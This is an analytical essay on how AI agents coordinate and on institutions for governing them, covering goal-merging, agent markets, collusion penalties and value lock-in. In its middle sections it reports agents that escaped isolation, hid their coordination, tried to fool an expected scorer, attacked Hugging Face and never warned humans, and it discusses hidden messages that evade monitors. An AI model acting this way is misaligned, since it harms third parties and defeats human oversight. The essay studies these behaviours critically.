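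Suppose systems A and B both want the same 100 units of computing power. If they fight over it, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but the fight destroys 20 units. A can therefore expect 48 units on average and B can expect 32. Instead, they could build a successor that divides the computing power so as to maximise

0.6 × ln(a) + 0.4 × ln(b)

Here a is the amount the successor spends on A's goal and b the amount it spends on B's. The logarithm (ln) makes each extra unit count for less than the one before. The successor will spend 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's, so A and B both do better than they would by fighting. Nobody has to enforce the deal afterwards, because A and B have shut themselves down.

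The economist Robin Hanson compared people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. In his view, people would mainly need the robots to respect their property, and robots that used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves would have a reason to do so. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace, so they wouldn't have that reason. If Dai is right, people can't count on property rights surviving just because AI systems find them useful too.

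Dai also saw a problem for AI that people can correct. A system that lets people shut it down apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to different people. If merging is a large advantage, correctable systems will tend to lose to systems that aren't correctable. Human companies and governments would be at a similar disadvantage, because they would still have to pay for contracts, managers and inspectors.

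### Checking another system's goals

A and B can agree on the formula only if each knows the other's goals. Today's AI models consist of billions of numbers, and researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from them. B could show A a version of itself that behaves well in every test A thinks of, and if B is capable enough to prove that it is trustworthy, it may also be capable enough to fake the proof.

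A and B could get around some of this by building the successor together, where both can watch, and handing over their resources a little at a time. If A hands over one unit and B then backs out, A has lost only that unit. But this doesn't help if the successor has a flaw that appears only once it controls most of the resources. A would still have to check what a new AI system will do when it becomes powerful, and human researchers haven't solved that problem either. B also has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a weight above 0.4, much as households had a reason to hide how much the factory's noise bothered them.

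Merging may therefore be a long way off, and AI systems will probably get better at coordinating only gradually. That would give people some warning, but it also means that systems could cause trouble well before they can merge. Copies of one model are the most likely to do so, because they start with much the same goals and have less need to check one another.

### The message board of July 2026

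In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got past its restrictions and found a place to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the records with OpenAI's permission.

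*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the board grew out of impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how it worked.

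The agents had trouble discovering their mistake because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report whether it had passed. Some tried to arrange for a report to reach the board after their runs ended, with little success. The agents could therefore spread information very well through the board, but they had trouble using it to find out that a belief they all shared was false. North would have seen this as a danger, since he thought a society needs ways to eliminate its errors.

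### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board was asking for help with its own task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. The second agent received a file of notes from the first and became the most important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

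Most of the messages were less hierarchical than that. Among those that a program could sort by type, about 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked for something, and fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination itself. Agents seem mostly to have read others' findings and joined whichever project looked useful.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over. Elsewhere, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan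 and went ahead when none replied.

Some conventions spread because they solved a common problem. When the board became crowded, an agent created an inbox for its replies, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers check who wrote a message. At least 19 agents signed a total of 429 messages. One agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

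Many experiments put an agent's own task at risk for the group. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find agents with little computing time left and persuade them to try something that might end their run. An agent that hesitated got messages urging it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, described this as "rational sacrifice" for the greater good, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). However, several of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already ruined their chances of passing.

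### Which agents objected

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were already using the board, and more than 90 percent of them took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

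The clearest case of restraint came from the agents' own rules. One agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the plan had also made two of the discoveries the attack depended on, so it objected only to this method, not to the attack itself.

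No agent warned a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering it. The agents' reasons for not doing so included that reporting wasn't their task and that they saw no way to reach anyone, although none of them looked for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority, so the agents had created a working procedure for objections that only agents could use.

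People, or software that people controlled, could still stop the agents. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People could have ended the runs earlier, but for several days they didn't because they weren't following what happened on the board.

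### What remains disputed

It is uncertain how much the agents gained by working together. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR (2026) cautions in a footnote that some of the coordination may have distracted them. But a lone agent couldn't have run some of the experiments.

Researchers also don't know why the agents were so willing to help one another. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on one internal research model. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it. The investigators, however, had agreed not to study the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. If it can, the episode is evidence about one company's training methods more than about AI in general.

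The evidence has weaknesses too. The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected any. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, apparently as small tests. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential details, although the investigators said they had noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

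Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote that compared with earlier incidents this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Mother Jones reports. That is her personal judgement, and some of the findings count against it. The agents were trying to get a passing score and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But an AI system can do damage without seeking power, as happened to Hugging Face.

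AI agents have probably organised themselves more than once. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI found agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. After the company rebuilt the system they had used, new agents began leaving notes again. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki, where agents shared answers to a timed research task. These agents said they came from OpenAI, but their claim is weaker evidence than the company's own records.

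The July episode partly supports Dai's argument. Hundreds of agents cooperated with very little overhead, without contracts or pay and mostly without checking one another's identity. But they didn't merge, and they had nearly the same goals from the start. The episode is much weaker evidence on whether AI systems with conflicting goals could trust one another. In earlier tests, teams of agents often coordinated badly even when they shared a goal.

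### A market inside a machine

Other researchers have designed agent societies on purpose. In the Harvard project *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and the payments determine which agents get credit for a result. The highest bidder acts next and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent acting when the system earns a reward collects it.

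Suppose a planner bids 3, a solver bids 5, a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the solver. The solver receives 8 from the checker, and the checker receives the 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The planner profits without receiving the reward, because its plan led to a point where the solver was willing to pay. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8. All agents also pay a regular rent. The system deletes agents that go bankrupt, replaces them with altered versions, and makes modified copies of the richest. A new agent's bid is set just above its competitors' so that it is tried at least once.

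The results are good but less striking than the headline figure suggests. On a set of maths problems, a group of deliberately limited agents improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent in its best run, but its average was 43.9, below the 51.9 scored by a single unrestricted agent built on the same model. On financial research, the group averaged 52.5 percent, above the single agent's 45.0. When Qi and colleagues removed the auction, the group's average fell only to 48.0, but when they stopped replacing failed agents with new variants, it fell to 26.0. Trying new agents thus seems to matter more than the bidding, at least in that test.

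People can follow this society fairly easily. It has 10 to 17 agents, according to the Kempner Institute, and a researcher can read each step and see who paid whom. People also set the rent, the rewards and the auction rules. That may change, because Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the researchers, wants to move towards "institutions of minds", in which agents would propose new rules for themselves. If people only approved these proposals, they would need to understand them as well as the agents did.

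A more immediate risk comes from the reward, because a market of this kind copies whatever earns money. If the July agents had worked in one and had learned to fool the scorer, the cheating agents would have earned a lot of money and multiplied, even with the rules working exactly as written.

### Public rules and penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) assume that agents may cheat, and try to ensure that they don't gain by it. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, because agents that behave well alone can still drift into collusion when they interact. They propose a "governance graph", a public set of rules specifying who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence.

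A companion paper tested the idea in a simulated market where AI agents choose how much to sell. Suppose two agents sell a product that costs nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units. If they compete, each sells 40 units at $40 and earns $1,600. If they collude, each sells 30 units at $60 and earns $1,800, and customers pay 50% more per unit. Each agent gains $200 from colluding, so if monitors catch them half the time, fining each more than $400 makes collusion unprofitable.

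The companion paper compared three versions of such a market, with 90 runs of each. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. With the governance graph, which penalised signs of collusion and let offenders return to good standing, severe collusion fell to about 6 percent of runs. The July agents also ignored their instructions, so both cases suggest that telling agents not to do something is a weak safeguard when they stand to gain from doing it.

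The graph's rules are public and it keeps a permanent log, so people can see what was punished and why. Whoever writes the rules can change them. The research team wrote them in the experiment, but in a real market a regulator or a platform owned by the sellers might. The log records only what the monitors notice, and Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which agents hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. A graph also governs only agents that have to pass through it, whereas the July agents met in a place nobody was supervising.

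### Registers and sixteen institutions

Outside a laboratory, enforcing a rule would first require knowing whose agent had broken it. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar whose survey with Koh left open which institutions agent markets would need, has proposed that governments register autonomous agents and give them a legal identity, as they already do for companies. A customer can sue a company because a public register lists it and where to find it. With a register of agents, a court could trace a broken contract to the agent that signed it and to a person or firm that must pay.

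Legislatures would control such a register, so voters would keep some power to change the rules. The register would show who is responsible for an agent but not what the agent is doing. In July, all the agents involved belonged to OpenAI, and registering them wouldn't have revealed the board. A register could have helped more with the German-language wiki, where the operators knew only what the agents themselves said about their origin. But agents that are already breaking the rules may not identify themselves, so websites would have to refuse unregistered agents.

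*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) calls for much more than a register. It starts from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society has to perform four functions. Each function needs the same four within itself, which makes sixteen institutions.

| What a society must do | Institutions that Ruan derives for agents |
|---|---|
| Obtain and use resources | Investment, production, enterprise, economic commitments |
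| Set and pursue common goals | Administration, executive, legislature, legitimate authority |
| Hold its members together | Allocation of interests, citizenship and enforcement, courts, shared norms |
| Preserve its values | Education, socialisation, moral community, ultimate values |

Ruan used this as a checklist for OpenClaw, a system in which many independent users run agents over the internet. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for them, although only about 12 percent were active in the period researchers studied. He divided each institution into four parts and looked for public evidence of all 64 parts. At most about 12 of them (19 percent) were present, and none of the institutions worked together. The agents had ways to pay and find one another but almost nothing that set common goals or preserved values.

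In Ruan's design, human values limit the rules, and the rules limit what agents may do for money, so people would have the final say. He suggests that code on a blockchain could enforce this. Agents would then find the rules hard to break, but people might also struggle to correct them unless the code lets somebody amend it.

Ruan concedes that Parsons's theory assumes that societies tend to hold together, whereas deceptive agents would treat institutions as obstacles. The agents on the July board had a division of labour, rules about ownership, a veto, a kind of precedent, and a habit of passing knowledge to their successors, so the board would have met several of Ruan's requirements while working against the people who ran it. A checklist of functions can show that a society of agents is likely to last, but people also need to know whose purposes it serves.

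### Could people keep up?

What agents do becomes harder to follow as their numbers grow. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. It lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to ASI, along with bigger models, new methods and AI that improves itself. No single agent in such a collective would have to be superintelligent, just as no employee can do everything their company does.

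Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the same money, spending rises 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each calculation. If all this continued for ten years, developers could run more than eight billion copies of a model for each one they run now. They stress that growth may slow long before then, and that each copy of a better model may need more computing power.

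AI could help people follow these collectives, as it helped the investigators in July. If agents produced ten times as much material each year and the cost of analysing a given amount fell to a quarter, the $400,000 bill would rise to $1 million after a year. A large company could afford that, but people would have no more time to read the results. In July, the AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators could only spot-check. *From AGI to ASI* advises human readers to ask an AI assistant for a summary, and gives the assistant detailed directions about what to include. This is convenient for a research report, but if people relied on such summaries to follow a society of agents, whoever wrote the directions would have a great deal of influence.

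Limits on the agents may work better than more analysis afterwards. A company could let agents communicate only through channels that people can read and pause, cap the number of agents that share a channel, and give each agent a simple way to alert a person. It would also have to watch for channels it hadn't approved, since OpenAI had intended its agents to have no channels.

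## Institutions that AI could keep unchanged for very long periods

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could make institutions last for millions of years. Such an institution would keep a fixed set of values, anything from a religion to a ban on certain weapons, and AI systems would do all the work it needed to survive. They claim that this would become technically possible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

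"Lock-in" is a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century, partly because no detailed report supported the idea.

An institution with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut its annual risk to about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could do this by storing its values without loss, having AI staff act on them faithfully, and preventing anyone from disrupting that work.

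### Storing the values

Past institutions relied on written texts, which leave gaps. People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead. It could be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. Whenever the rules were unclear, the institution would start up the stored mind and ask it.

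Computers can protect such a record very well by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong by the next inspection. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 inspections, and with five, about once in 100,000. At each inspection, the computer uses the majority to repair the damaged copies. This works only if the errors are independent. If all five copies were in one building, a meteor that hit it would destroy them all, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

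A stored mind would also help with succession. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, and the old religion gradually returned after he died. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most rulers evidently lose power for other reasons, so an immortal ruler would still need loyal staff.

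### Staff who want nothing else

Human officials take bribes and protect their departments because they want money, status and safety as well as their institution's goal. Finnveden and colleagues think AI staff could share that goal and have no competing desires. This assumes that people can align AI, which they haven't yet learned to do reliably. But lock-in would need only an easier version of alignment. The AI staff wouldn't have to be more capable than people, and their values would have to be only roughly right. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals.

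Even well-aligned staff might change as they learned on the job. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state, or have less experienced copies check their work. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agreed.

Suppose the founders store an AI judge whose task is to preserve democracy. A century later, a citizen makes a million digital copies of herself and demands a million votes. Copies of the judge that first hear about the rights of digital people agree with her, while copies that first hear that she could outvote a city refuse. The institution could follow the majority of the copies, but that wouldn't reveal what the founders wanted, because they had never thought about the question. Finnveden and colleagues say that a cautious institution could choose a tolerable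 compromise and keep its staff away from such questions in future. At the extreme, it could stop progress in philosophy and technology. To stay unchanged, the institution would therefore have to avoid learning some things that might show it was wrong.

Majority votes also remove only random errors. The agents on the July message board believed in a scorer that didn't exist, and a vote among hundreds of them would have confirmed the mistake. To find faults that all copies share, Finnveden and colleagues rely on extensive tests and on tools for reading an AI system's internal workings. Tests alone can fail because a disloyal system could behave well until it receives a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. The tools would have to catch what the tests missed, but they aren't yet good enough.

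Finnveden and colleagues are least confident about this step. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of a book in which the philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument. Hanson pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values, and that software "rots" even though it doesn't age.

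Resetting the staff partly answers this objection, since a restored program is identical to the original. But software often stops working because its surroundings have changed, and a judge restored after a century would have the same problem. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. That would keep the judge's surroundings familiar, but it would deprive people of the enormous benefits those changes might have brought.

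### Revolt, conquest and disaster

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. To rule out conquest, Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers jointly set up and arm the institution. No other power on Earth could then match it, although an alien civilisation might eventually defeat it.

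Many revolts succeed because soldiers or police stop defending the government. An institution with loyal AI forces wouldn't need people to defend it, and Kulveit and colleagues see that need as a protection for citizens. New technology has also upset old institutions, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an invention could help a weak group defeat an institution with unlimited loyal AI workers, and new technology would stop being a source of change once people or AI had invented everything important.

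Natural disasters would be less dangerous to AI systems than they are to people. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving them for a million years. AI systems should do better, because they don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun for several years.

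The institution would still have to watch for plots. In the most extreme version, each person would have a separate AI system watching them all the time. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could do roughly as many calculations as a human brain. For eight billion people, that comes to about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output at the time. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range they give, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion after 20 years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction or leave to found a rival civilisation in space.

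MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that lock-in is possible even if rivals remain. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AI enforce it indefinitely, provided each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. Verifying this loyalty would be much harder than counting chips in a data centre. Weapons that strongly favoured defenders could also preserve a balance of power without a treaty.

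MacAskill adds that a government wouldn't need all the technology for lock-in at the start. It could secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would cover 10,230 years, and a government with a 90 percent chance of surviving each would have a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. This calculation assumes that each stage is no riskier than the one before, although it lasts twice as long. If every stage lasted ten years, the same odds would give the government a 35 percent chance of lasting a century.

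### Can goodness compete?

An institution can stay faithful to its values and still lose to rivals if acting on those values uses resources it needs to compete. In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether AI systems that serve good values, such as preventing suffering, would lose to equally capable systems that serve worse ones. He set aside whether people can compete with AI as workers, since he thinks they eventually can't.

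Suppose two blocs start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year on it. Bloc A reinvests everything. Bloc B spends a tenth of its earnings on hospitals, parks and other things people want, so its wealth grows by only 9 percent a year.

| Years | Bloc A's wealth, as a multiple of its start | Bloc B's wealth, as a multiple of its start | Bloc B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
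| 25 | 11 | 9 | 44% |
| 50 | 117 | 74 | 39% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 5,529 | 29% |
| 200 | 190 million | 31 million | 14% |

After 100 years, Bloc B has more than 5,000 times its original wealth, so its people are in danger only if A can use its advantage, by then about 2.5 to 1, to conquer B or outbid it for land and energy. Real growth would also meet physical limits. If both blocs stopped growing after 25 years, B would keep 44 percent of their combined wealth.

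The example assumes that looking after people always takes the same share of B's earnings. If B instead starts with 100 units of wealth and needs one unit a year however rich it gets, it still grows by 9 percent in the first year, but the cost soon becomes trivial, and B's share of total wealth never falls below about 47 percent. So a bloc could afford to keep its people comfortable by today's standards almost indefinitely. Its share would keep falling if people's demands grew as fast as the economy, or if serving them meant making every decision more slowly.

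B could also copy A's strategy, reinvest everything for a century and spend the money on people afterwards. Carlsmith discusses this possibility as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that people with good values can do whatever a ruthless competitor does, and differ only in how they use the winnings. But someone who needs a hospital now can't wait 100 years. Carlsmith gives other reasons the assumption may fail. Good institutions may refuse to lie or cheat, have fragile human bodies to protect, and stop to consider whether their plans are wrong.

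### Limits on competition

If both blocs had to spend a tenth of their earnings on people, both would grow by 9 percent a year and Bloc B would keep half the total. A yearly payment from A to B could also keep them equal. If each starts with 100, A has 110 after a year and B has 109, so A would have to pay B 0.5. With a reliable ban on conquest, B's share would still fall to 29 percent after a century, but the decline would be much less dangerous.

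Bloc A might agree to some of this to avoid an arms race, which would cost both blocs money they would rather spend elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could enforce such a compromise by designing AI systems that represent both sides' interests and giving those systems military power. This resembles Dai's idea of AI systems that merge their goals, except that the original rivals would remain.

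Carlsmith's hardest case is a locust-like rival that values growth and consumption for their own sake. It might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. A compromise that slowed it down would deny it what it wanted, so others would have to keep it from arising or gaining power. Carlsmith finds the control this would require frightening, but still thinks the best futures need a good deal of it. He warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would need intelligence and might be conscious.

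Hanson objects that central powers strong enough to limit competition could impose their own values on everyone, and he expects values to converge much faster under such powers than through competition. This is a good reason to prefer narrow limits. Inspectors could enforce a ban on conquest by watching armies and weapons factories, whereas a rule about spending on people would require them to examine a country's whole economy and decide what counts as a benefit. But a ban on conquest wouldn't protect B from being outbid.

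### Why lasting is not enough

An institution that never changes may do its job reliably and still fail the other two tests of viability. MacAskill compares restarting a stored AI judge to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. In 1860 that constitution allowed slavery, as did 15 of the 33 states. An amendment needed the approval of 25 states, so the 18 free states couldn't have abolished slavery even if they all agreed. An AI army that enforced the constitution perfectly would have stopped the South from seceding, but it would also have protected slavery in any state that wanted to keep it. Abolition came only after a civil war brought down the southern governments.

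Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Its stability could protect basic rights and prevent a future dictator from locking in something worse. Such an institution could pass the test of correction if voters were free to disagree with it.

Elections might not be enough to correct an institution that can design its voters. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with designed preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A government that designed its citizens to approve of it could hold honest elections and win them all. Citizens would say in surveys that they were content, and neither their votes nor their complaints would reveal a mistake. To remain correctable, an institution would have to give up control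 over the values of the people who judge it.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises writers on the long-term future, including Finnveden and colleagues, for paying too little attention to how institutions steer societies towards or away from disaster. It suggests that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best final state. This fits North's view that a society must be able to eliminate its errors.

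One way to keep that ability is to set an end date. *Better Futures*, from Forethought, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among its proposals for keeping options open. For example, the two blocs could ban conquest for 20 years and let the ban lapse unless both populations voted to renew it. The AI systems enforcing the ban would have to accept its expiry, and neither government could be allowed to spend the 20 years ensuring that its people would vote as it wished.
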